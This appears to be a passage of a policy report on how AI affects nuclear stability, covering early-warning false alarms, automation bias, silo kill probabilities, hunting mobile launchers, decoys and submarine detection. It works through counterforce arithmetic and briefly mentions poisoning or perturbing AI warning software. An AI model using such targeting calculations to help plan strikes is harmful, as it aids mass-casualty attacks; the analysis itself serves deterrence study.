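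Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's early AI programmes, quotes this testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Elsewhere, Cotton named fairly modest uses, such as processing intelligence and tracking the state of his own forces. At a 2025 conference covered by TWZ, Air Force officers said they also wanted AI to route messages, and insisted that the president would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

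It is hard to tell how fast AI is entering nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that integration is under way without the safety frameworks it needs. Both may be right, since even a slow programme can go ahead before rules are written. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to use AI in nuclear command.

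### Time to think, or a faster tempo

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the hopeful case for using AI in early warning. Faster missiles have cut the time between launch and impact, but software that recognises a launch sooner could restore some of the lost warning time. People in a hurry tend to rely on intuition, so a few more minutes might help a leader reason more carefully and notice that a warning is false.

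Some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that rapid AI analysis might instead encourage leaders to decide sooner, which would speed up the conflict and use up the time saved. For example, a president who sees a high confidence score in minute 5 may feel little need to wait until minute 17.

Horowitz describes how conventional war could lead to the same result. If armies fight at the speed of their computers, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch under attack, or give lower commanders authority to fire. Conventional forces are speeding up. An American tool built on AI agents is meant to give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). Agahi writes that during the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to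 identify possible targets and greatly reduced the time this took. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). However, Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster war need not undermine deterrence.

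Who gets the saved time probably depends on what sets the deadline. After a warning of attack, the missiles' flight time sets the deadline, and a president gains little by answering in minute 8 instead of minute 17. A conventional war often has no fixed deadline, so the side that plans faster can use the saved time to move first, and its opponent must then hurry to keep up. This makes the hopeful claim more plausible for the half hour after a warning and the worry about tempo more plausible for the days before it.

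According to the workshop summary, the belief that AI will provide more decision time and greater stability remains "untested against alternative approaches" that might achieve as much with less risk. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to compare AI with changes in doctrine, reorganisation and simpler technical upgrades before it adopts anything.

Even a rough comparison shows that AI would relieve time pressure less than some other measures would. On Blair's schedule, perfect software for assessing warnings would gain about three minutes, while Winnefeld's delayed order would gain hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, points out, without recommending it, that eliminating silo missiles would remove the need to launch them on warning. These alternatives suit a country with submarines at sea, but three minutes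 might matter a great deal to a state that expects to lose nearly everything in a first strike.

### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Extra minutes help only if the leader can make good use of the warning. How far he should believe it depends partly on the detector and partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two:

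chance that the attack is real = (h × prior) / (h × prior + f × (1 − prior))

Here h is the detector's sensitivity, the share of real attacks that set it off, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of attack-free periods in which it goes off.

A hypothetical detector reports once a day whether an attack is under way. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one, or about once every three years. If, in calm times, the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, or about one every 270 years, ten million days would contain about 100 attacks. The detector would catch about 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. About 1 per cent of its alarms, 99 in about 10,100, would therefore be real.

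If a crisis were so severe that the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 each day, 10,000 such days would again contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them and raise only about 10 false alarms. An alarm would then have a 91 per cent chance of being real, even though the detector and the message on the screen were the same as before.

| Detector | Chance the attack is real, prior 1 in 100,000 | Chance the attack is real, prior 1 in 100 |
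|---|---|---|
| As described | 1% | 91% |
| With perfect sensitivity | 1% | 91% |
| With a tenth of the false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| Two independent detectors that agree | 91% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include speed, and detecting the last 1 per cent of attacks makes no visible difference to the result. Cutting false alarms helps, which is a good argument for software like Northrop Grumman's, but it would take a thousandfold cut to raise the calm-time figure to 91 per cent. A leader's belief about the adversary can raise his confidence in a warning just as much. If he puts the prior at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, he will feel 91 per cent sure that an attack is under way when there is a 99 per cent chance that the alarm is false. A faster sensor would only lead him to that mistake sooner.

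A crisis can also make the detector less accurate, because forces are moving and some reporting rules loosen. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that a crisis alarm was real would fall from 91 to 50 per cent.

The bottom row of the table shows why American procedure calls for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. The benefit depends on the sensors being independent, and AI could weaken that independence by fusing all the data into one picture. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 a fault in the shared software makes both sensors appear to show an attack. In calm times, if both showed an attack, the chance that it was real would then be 9 per cent instead of 91. Fusion can still help sort tracks, but officers would need a way to look at each sensor separately.

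### Learning from simulated attacks

All these figures assume that somebody knows how often the detector is wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that it gives false alarms on no more than one day in a thousand, engineers would have to run it for about 3,000 days without a false alarm. That is more than eight years, and they would probably have changed the software by then. They also cannot measure how reliably it would detect a real nuclear attack.

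Developers of machine learning face the same shortage of real examples when they train a system. Horowitz points out that they would have to train a detector of nuclear attacks on simulations, which makes hidden flaws more likely. The shortage matters less for recognizing a launch, because missile tests and space launches provide real data. Agahi describes how a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known ones. It could also look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Both would be valuable because many past alarms began with a technical fault.

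Deciding whether a launch is part of an attack is harder, and Agahi doubts that AI would grasp the political and military context. The training examples for this task have to come from someone's idea of what an attack would look like, so a program trained on them learns its designers' expectations. If the designers simulated only huge salvoes, the program might dismiss a small attack, or it might be far too confident that a harmless event was an attack because it resembled the simulation. More tests with the same simulator would not reveal the problem. The Defense Innovation Unit favours companies whose products can generate or use synthetic data, and companies that can check their models against realistic operational cases. Such checks should help with recognising missiles, but they cannot supply an example of a nuclear war.

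*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have accepted the false alarm of November 1979 as real, because the alarm came from a realistic exercise tape containing just the data that a real attack would produce. Somebody had to look outside those data to see the mistake. This argument is persuasive if the AI receives its data after the point where the tape's data entered the system. But the radar sites had detected nothing, so an AI connected directly to them might have exposed the error faster than the officers did. To catch such errors, a designer would have to know in advance where the fault would occur, or keep several separate routes to the sensors.

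Someone might also deliberately deceive the software. The background papers for the 2025 workshop mention tampering with the training data and making changes to an input that are invisible to people but cause an AI to misread it. A state planning an attack would want to hide its missiles. A third party, or an attacker hoping to discredit the warning system beforehand, might prefer to make the software detect missiles that aren't there.

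### Trusting the machine too much or too little

The usual answer to these weaknesses is to keep a person in charge. The protection this gives depends on whether the person would overrule the machine, as Petrov did in 1983. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, makes people less likely to do so.

Horowitz cites a 1999 experiment in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and those without it did better. People with the aid missed events that it did not report, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right. The second error is more alarming for missile warning, because an operator might believe the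 computer even when an independent radar shows nothing.

Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn later asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew only a little about AI were more likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were less likely to do so. Neither experiment used missile-warning officers, who train for the job and know the consequences of a mistake. But in 2003, soldiers operating American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft after trusting the system's incorrect identification of them.

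A more accurate warning computer can let more false alarms reach the president if officers trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer gives one false alarm a year and officers catch 99 in 100. One false alarm then reaches the president every 100 years on average. A new computer gives only one false alarm every ten years, but officers trust it so much that they catch only 80 in 100. One then reaches the president every 50 years on average. Testing the software alone is therefore not enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

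People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz describes a typical life cycle in three stages:

1. Automation bias: enthusiasm runs ahead of the technology, and users stop looking for errors.
2. The trust gap: accidents and disappointments make users wary, although the technology has improved. During the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked well.
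3. Calibration: with experience, users' trust comes to match what the technology can do.

Horowitz expects the first stage to be the most dangerous for stability. In the second stage, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm, though he allows that a little excess distrust may be a useful safeguard in missile warning. He does not think every technology goes through this cycle.

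The third stage is hard to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how much to trust a machine by seeing when it is right and when it is wrong. A pilot gets that feedback on every flight, but a warning officer might serve for years without a serious false alarm, and nobody has ever seen a real attack. Exercises can help, though they depend on simulations too. Horowitz hopes that training will help, as will a generation that has grown up with AI. But using a chatbot that is usually right about everyday matters seems as likely to encourage the first stage as the third.

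A human decision-maker also needs independent information to judge a system's recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation to the president. The president would still make the decision, which would satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop", but he would know nothing about the attack except what the system had told him.

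### AI outside the warning system

AI could influence a nuclear decision even if governments kept it out of nuclear warning altogether. Leaders learn about a crisis from ordinary intelligence reports, satellite images and briefings. AI is increasingly used in all of these, and leaders may not know it. Shanahan thinks this indirect influence is harder to control than the obvious danger of letting a machine launch missiles.

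A hypothetical case shows how the effect could build up. An image-recognition program labels some lorries near a missile base as mobile launchers, with moderate confidence. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary leaves out the word "possible". A second office uses the summary in its own assessment, which now looks like independent confirmation. By the evening, officials are telling the president that the enemy is dispersing its launchers. If a missile warning arrives that night, he will already think an attack is more likely than the evidence supports, even though every part of the warning system may have worked perfectly.

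Ordinary human error can produce the same chain. Shanahan grants that some of these effects may differ little from those before AI, but fears that errors could compound as more models feed into one another. A crisis would leave little time to trace those errors. Adversaries could add to the confusion with faked recordings of leaders or disinformation written by language models. Agahi cites the conventional strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people in February 2026, as a warning about acting on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them.

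Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies that trace how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence a nuclear decision. Disclosure would take little effort, but a label alone would soon become uninformative if nearly every report had passed through a language model at some point. A president would benefit more from knowing which judgements came from a machine and whether anyone had checked them against the original evidence.

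## Silos, mobile launchers and bombers: surviving an attack on land

A leader who expects most of his weapons to survive an attack can wait to check whether a warning is real. On land, a silo can withstand the blast unless a warhead lands very close, while mobile launchers and bombers can leave before the warhead arrives. AI could help an attacker a good deal against mobile launchers but adds little against silos.

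### How close a warhead must land

A silo's position is no secret, so the attacker only has to land a warhead close enough. Two distances decide whether he succeeds. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the usual measure of aiming error, and half of all warheads land within that distance of the target. Evans and Schwalbe (2017), in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces*, a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, give the textbook formula for a warhead that works properly:

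chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target when its aiming error equals its lethal radius, and a 94 per cent chance when the error is half that radius.

The lethal radius depends on the warhead's explosive power and the pressure the silo can withstand. By Evans and Schwalbe's approximation, a 200-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of about 200 metres against a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. The radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, so halving the aiming error helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

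If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, 85 per cent of the warheads work, and a warhead must land within 200 metres to destroy a silo, the result depends on accuracy. With an aiming error of 200 metres, half of the working warheads land close enough, so each warhead has a 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5 per cent chance of destroying its silo. A silo has a 0.575², or 33 per cent, chance of surviving both warheads, so about 132 silos survive.

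| Aiming error (CEP) | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Silos surviving, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 14% | 299 |
| 200 m | 43% | 132 |
| 100 m | 80% | 16 or 17 |
| 50 m | 85% | 9 |

Halving the error from 200 to 100 metres reduces the number of surviving silos by nearly nine tenths. Halving it again makes little difference, because at almost every remaining silo, both incoming warheads failed to work.

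An attacker can't be sure which row applies, because he cannot rehearse an attack with hundreds of warheads. If he expects an error of 100 metres and gets 150, about 63 missiles survive instead of 16. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Scientific American, 1983) concluded from such uncertainties that people were exaggerating the vulnerability of American silos.

### Would hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive?

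Falcone and colleagues write that simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) show that hundreds of American Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp describe these simulations of Russian attacks on 400 silos. They modeled attacks with one, two or three warheads per silo, and then with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed, and ran each attack 10,000 times. The lightest attack left about 205 missiles and the heaviest about 102, so "hundreds" fits only the lighter end of the range. An earlier version in Montoya's undergraduate thesis, *No Winning Moves* (2021), left 132 to 225 missiles, but in that version Russia also attacked refineries, ports and the electricity grid, and had 520 warheads left over.

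Two of the assumptions favour Russia: every missile works, and no explosion disturbs the warheads arriving after it. Such disturbance, called fratricide, is a serious problem for attackers. A ground burst throws up a cloud of debris that can destroy later warheads and takes about 20 minutes to settle.

Even with such generous assumptions, the simulated Russia does much worse than the attacker in the third row of the table because its warheads are less accurate. One perfectly reliable warhead per silo leaves 205 of 400 missiles, so each warhead has about a 49 per cent chance of destroying its silo, which means that its aiming error is about equal to the lethal radius. The heaviest attack used some 1,386 warheads, and the extra ones must have had only about a 25 per cent chance each, presumably because Russia had already used its most accurate weapons. If the errors were half as large, one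 warhead per silo would leave about 28 missiles instead of 205.

So the simulation is a good guide as long as Russian warheads are about as inaccurate as it assumes. Evans and Schwalbe are less confident about the 2030s, when they think American silos might not survive a large attack. They also think building harder silos would no longer help much once enemy warheads missed by less than about 150 feet (46 metres).

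American missiles have already improved in this way. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, calculated that one American land-based missile warhead had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 3,000 pounds per square inch in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For the best submarine warhead, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. Better accuracy also reduces fratricide, because the dust over a silo that is still intact comes mainly from near misses. In their model, two modern submarine warheads per target, with spare missiles replacing any that fail on launch, destroy all 200 silos. This result and the MIT result can both be right, since the MIT result concerns Russian warheads. Together they imply that Russia and China have more reason than the United States to worry about their silos.

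Montoya and Kemp argue that even 102 missiles would be enough. By their count, 300 of the 400 American missiles would be aimed at Russian nuclear forces, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, those 300 targets would no longer matter, and 102 missiles would remain for the other targets. This argument works best if Russia fires everything. After a smaller attack, more American missiles would survive, but more of the Russian weapons they were meant to destroy would also remain.

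In their reply, War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams object that the simulation has Russia firing only once. If the American missiles could not launch promptly, Russia could fire, check the damage by satellite and fire again at the silos still standing, which would save warheads. In the 200-metre example, three waves that each sent one warhead at every surviving silo would use 762 warheads and leave 76 missiles, whereas 800 fired together would leave 132. But the plan fails if the United States retaliates after the first wave, so the objection, like the worry about a race back to alert, counts mainly against disabling the missiles.

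Even vulnerable silos greatly increase the number of warheads an attacker needs for a first strike. Evans and Schwalbe calculate that an attacker who wants to leave no more than 20 silos intact would need 17 times as many warheads against 800 silos as against 100.

AI matters least for silos, because an attacker can find them without it. The gains in accuracy came from better guidance and fuses, and American launch centres gained the ability to reassign targets within minutes in the 1990s. AI may help engineers design still better guidance, but physical testing and production would take years, giving rivals some chance to notice. The exception would be a "shell game", in which a state builds many shelters and puts missiles in only some of them. Software that could work out from traffic, heat or maintenance which shelters were full would defeat the scheme, because the shelters are less hardened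 than silos.

### The circle around a moving launcher

A mobile launcher has little protection except that the attacker doesn't know where it is. Evans and Schwalbe assume that a launcher can withstand 15 to 30 pounds per square inch, about a hundredth of the figure for a silo.

Suppose the attacker saw a launcher at a known point a time t ago, and that it drives at speed v. It may now be anywhere inside a circle of radius vt. One warhead covers a circle of radius R, so dividing one area by the other gives roughly

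warheads needed = π(vt)² / πR² = (vt/R)²

The table uses a speed of 40 kilometres an hour.

| Minutes since the last sighting | Distance it may have gone | Warheads needed, lethal radius 3 km | Warheads needed, lethal radius 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 km | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.7 km | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 20 km | 44 | 178 |
| 60 | 40 km | 178 | 711 |

Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 reduces the number of warheads the attacker needs by a factor of nine. The 3-kilometre radius favours the attacker, as Evans and Schwalbe give radii of about 0.7 to 1.6 kilometres for warheads of 100 to 500 kilotons. Circles must also overlap to cover an area, which adds about a fifth to the number of warheads needed.

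A launcher that has to stay on roads can only be somewhere along a few lines, not anywhere in the circle, so the number of warheads needed to destroy it grows in proportion to t instead of t². If four roads lead away from the last sighting, the attacker has to cover 80 kilometres of road after 30 minutes' driving. With a lethal radius of 3 kilometres, that takes about 13 warheads, compared with 44 for the whole circle. A launcher that can cross fields is therefore much safer, even if it drives more slowly.

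If the attacker has no recent sighting of the launchers, they are very safe. Evans and Schwalbe found that if launchers were spread over 64,000 square kilometres of the American missile bases, an attacker would need 10,000 to 45,000 warheads to cover the area. Even the lower figure exceeds the number of usable warheads in the world. Survival is less certain for launchers that are parked in garrisons in peacetime and try to escape after a warning. Evans and Schwalbe conclude that their survival against 1,000 warheads could be "anywhere from zero to outstanding", depending on the number of garrisons, the warning time and the roads.

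### What AI takes off the delay

The delay t has four parts: the age of the last sighting, the time to recognise the launcher, the time to pass on its position and approve a strike, and the weapon's flight time. AI mainly shortens the time to recognise the launcher.

Radar satellites produce images at night and through cloud, and newer processing can also pick out moving vehicles. A program can search every image for truck-sized objects, compare the image with earlier ones of the same road, send a drone for a closer look, and then follow the vehicle in the drone's video. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how algorithms could combine such sources quickly enough to track launchers in nearly real time.

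The next table uses invented times, a missile fired from a nearby submarine, and the earlier speed and 3-kilometre radius.

| Method | Age of sighting | Recognition | Relay and approval | Flight | Total | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and human analysts | 12 min | 20 min | 5 min | 15 min | 52 min | 134 |
| Satellite and AI | 12 min | 1 min | 5 min | 15 min | 33 min | 54 |
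| Drone watching continuously, and AI | 0 min | 1 min | 5 min | 15 min | 21 min | 22 |

AI greatly reduces the number of warheads the attack needs, but using 22 warheads on one launcher is still a very bad exchange for the attacker. In the last row, most of the delay is flight time, which better image analysis cannot reduce. To do much better, the attacker needs weapons that are already close, such as armed drones overhead, or weapons that can receive a new target position in flight.

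Horowitz objects to the fear of AI-assisted disarming strikes because the attacker must track the launchers, relay their positions and strike them all at once. Each step can fail. If detection, identification, relay and strike each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 66 per cent of the time, and about 17 of 50 launchers survive. If AI made only detection perfect, about 14 would survive. The objection is persuasive if AI improves a single step, but AI could improve several together, and a small force leaves the attacker fewer launchers to find.

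Lieber and Press make their case with just such a small force. They modelled an American search for mobile missiles in North Korea:

- A radar satellite passing within range can see, on average, 90 per cent of the country's roads. If the United States and its allies shared their satellites, the gap between useful passes could be as short as 24 minutes.
- Four large drones flying outside North Korean airspace could continuously watch 54 per cent of the roads. Mountains and distance hide the rest.
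- Four stealthy drones inside the country could reach a position to identify a vehicle on 84 per cent of the roads within five minutes.
- The two groups of drones together would cover 97 per cent of the roads.

Surveillance that covers a road does not necessarily show which truck on it carries a missile, and the stealthy drones would have to survive North Korean air defences. Russia is also about 140 times as large as North Korea. Lieber and Press argue that nobody can take hiding for granted any longer, though they do not claim it has become impossible. They add that concealment can fail abruptly, so a force may be safe one year and exposed the next without its owner knowing.

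They also think that accuracy has weakened one inhibition against such a strike. They modelled attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea, which might be weapon stores or shelters for launchers. Fallout from ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs could destroy the same sites while exploding high enough to avoid most fallout. If the sites were outside cities, this attack would kill about as many people as a conventional operation. A leader might consider it even if he had ruled out the larger one.

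Besides speeding up analysis, AI could threaten launchers by making satellites cheaper, which would shorten the gap between satellite passes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, because so much of that cost is engineering and paperwork. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to watch launchers almost continuously. The saving is a forecast, however, and factories, launch sites and materials would not become ten times cheaper just because the design work did.

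### Hunting launchers in Iraq and Iran

Real searches for mobile launchers have been less successful than models predict. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had "enormous difficulty" finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but the US Air Force's official survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any, and some of the targets may have been decoys or ordinary lorries.

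Sensors were far better by the time Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. After twelve days of war, Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. But when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers. Either Iran had replaced its losses quickly or one of the counts was inaccurate.

The estimates from the 2026 war also disagree. QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers* gives the Israeli figure for March. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported the American figure for CNN in early April, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes* gives both the American figure and a newer Israeli estimate.

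| Estimate | Share of launchers left | Out of about 470 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, March | 40%, the rest destroyed or disabled | 188 |
| US intelligence, early April | about 50% intact, perhaps including buried ones | 235 |
| Israeli officials, early April | about 25% operational, excluding buried ones | 118 |

Much of the disagreement is probably about launchers trapped in tunnels behind collapsed entrances. They could not fire that day, but crews might dig them out later. Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability* attributes the survival of much of the arsenal partly to Iran's tunnels and underground sites.

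Iran lost about 2 per cent of its remaining launchers per day over five weeks by the American estimate, and about 4 per cent by the lowest Israeli estimate. A disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all of the target country's launchers within about an hour, before the survivors could fire. The attackers in Iran had also had months to study their targets, and every Iranian launch showed them where a launcher was. An attacker planning a nuclear first strike would have no such launches to follow.

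The comparison understates a nuclear attacker's chances in one respect. A conventional bomb has to hit the launcher or land very near it, whereas a nuclear warhead could miss by a kilometre and still succeed. Many launchers that escaped in Iran because the aircraft arrived ten minutes late would not have escaped a nuclear weapon. Tunnels would also offer less protection, though still some.

Public accounts do not distinguish how much the US military's AI targeting contributed to the launcher hunt from how much drones, spies or control of the air did. The campaign does show that half the launchers can survive for weeks even when the attacker identifies targets faster. Recognising a launcher sooner helps the attacker little once it is under a mountain.

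Even afterwards, it was hard to count what was left. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, puts the pre-war stock of missiles, as distinct from launchers, at anywhere from 2,500 to 6,000. In November 2026, American officials thought Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". A leader planning a nuclear first strike would need an accurate count beforehand, because the other side would retaliate with the launchers missing from his list.

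### Bombers on the ground

A bomber survives an attack by leaving its base in time. Evans and Schwalbe think that most or all American nuclear bombers could probably take off in time if they were on full alert, but that bombers off alert are "extremely vulnerable" even to a small attack. Lowther and Williams note that American bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991, and that crews would first have to bring the weapons out of storage.

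A runway also limits how many aircraft can escape. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, the crews need 10 minutes to get the warning and start their engines, and one bomber can take off each minute. Five bombers can then escape from each base, if we ignore the time they need to fly clear of the blast. If 20 bombers share one base, 15 are lost, but spreading them evenly over four bases saves all 20.

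Ukraine showed on 1 June 2025 that an attacker may give no warning. Its security service hid 117 small drones in wooden cabins on lorries, had the lorries driven close to several Russian air bases, and launched the drones through the cabin roofs. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed 10, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

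AI had a supporting role. Operators controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, and the security service said that software flew them along a planned route when the signal failed. The service had also used images of old Soviet bombers to train the software to identify the aircraft's weakest points. Secrecy and 18 months of preparation seem to have mattered more. Better software could let one team attack more bases without depending on phone signals, but the team would still have to get the drones to the bases.

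No early-warning satellite could have detected this raid, because it involved no missile launch. The defenses against such a raid are dispersal, shelters, guards and jammers, which are much less dangerous than a policy of launching under attack and, unlike that policy, do not depend on detecting a missile launch. The raid did not come close to disarming Russia, whose silos, mobile launchers and submarines were unaffected. A similar raid would matter more to a state that relies heavily on aircraft. The raid was also ambiguous in a way that a nuclear exchange would not be, because the bombers Ukraine attacked were launching conventional missiles at its cities but were also part of Russia's nuclear force.

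### Hiding with the help of AI

The defender can use AI as well. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the fullest case for the defender in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He doubts that AI will make the battlefield transparent, because it can also help a state deceive its enemy's sensors and the programs that interpret their data.

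A defender could use AI in several practical ways:

- Software could plan routes and departure times so that launchers are under cover when satellites pass, and vary them so that the enemy finds no pattern.
- Engineers could test a decoy against image-recognition programs and keep changing its shape, heat and radar reflection until the programs mistook it for a launcher.
- False radio traffic and false vehicle movements could make an empty site look busy.

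The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how many decoys a state would need. If each launcher has d decoys and the attacker mistakes a share m of them for real launchers, the number of targets grows by a factor of 1 + m × d. Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 reduced the number of warheads needed by a factor of nine. To offset that reduction, the defender needs eight decoys per launcher if they fool the attacker every time, or 16 if they work half the time. That is a lot of decoys, but a dummy vehicle costs much less than a nuclear warhead.

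Lieber and Press expect the hunters to win this contest more often than not. Hunters tend to be richer, and they use many kinds of sensor, so a decoy that fools a radar satellite may not fool a drone. Hiding also has drawbacks. Launchers that stay off the radio are harder to find, but their own commanders have more trouble reaching them. Launchers that avoid coastal roads crowd into a smaller area inland. Extra guards may show the enemy which sites are important.

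Despite these objections, Geist's argument keeps one advantage, which is that the defender only has to leave the enemy unsure whether he has found everything. An attacker can test his software on exercises and old images, but he cannot find out before the war which of today's launchers are fakes. That doubt is likely to last if the defender is a large country with varied terrain and money for decoys. A small state with few roads and a much richer enemy is less able to create it.

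## Submarines: whether AI can find them

Ballistic-missile submarines survive by hiding, as mobile launchers do, but they have far more room. American submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Satellites cannot image them at depth because light and radio waves fade quickly in water. If AI could find such submarines anyway, the states with the best reason to wait before retaliating would lose that reason.

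### How navies hunt submarines

Sound travels well in water, so submarine hunters mostly listen. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. It gives a direction but no reliable distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre and take several bearings to estimate how far away the submarine is. Modern boats are so quiet that HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, a British and a French missile submarine, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

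Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But because the echo has to travel back to the hunter, the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, and can steer clear. Navies can partly overcome this by placing silent receivers well away from the source.

Other methods rely on physical traces. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. A detector that works at 1 kilometre would have to be 216 times as sensitive to work at 6 kilometres, the range some people claim for new quantum magnetometers. It would also pick up more natural magnetic noise. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis, therefore predicts that such sensors will improve detection without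 upsetting deterrence.

The ranges below come from *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a technical study by an analyst who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985. The passive sonar figures are Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa.

| Method | Approximate range | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
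| Passive sonar towed by a ship | 1–6 km against a slow submarine, up to 49 km against a fast one | Quiet boats and a noisy sea |
| Passive sonar array on the seabed | 5–63 km against a slow submarine, up to 90 km against a fast one | It cannot move, and an enemy can cut its cables |
| Active sonar, Yellow Sea | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | The submarine hears it first |
| Magnetic detector, usually on an aircraft | About 1 km | The field weakens very quickly |
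| Radar satellite looking for wakes | No reliable range against a deep, slow boat | Wind, waves and the wakes of ships |
| Laser satellite | Upper layers of clear water only | Cloud, and false echoes from other objects |

The easiest way to track a submarine is to follow it from its home port, according to the Hoover Institution, an American research institute. American attack submarines did this to Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that American forces could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". This depended on American submarines being much quieter than the Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China.

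### Regaining a lost contact

Suppose a hunter loses track of a submarine that sails at 5 knots, or 9.3 kilometres an hour. A day later it could be anywhere within 222 kilometres of where it was lost, an area of about 155,000 square kilometres. A sensor with a detection radius of 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, so covering the whole area would take roughly 490 sensors. This is the same formula as for mobile launchers, (vt/R)², with sensors in place of warheads.

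| Time since contact | Possible area | Sensors needed, 10 km radius | Sensors needed, 20 km radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 270 km² | 1 | 1 |
| 6 hours | 9,700 km² | 31 | 8 |
| 1 day | 155,000 km² | 490 | 120 |
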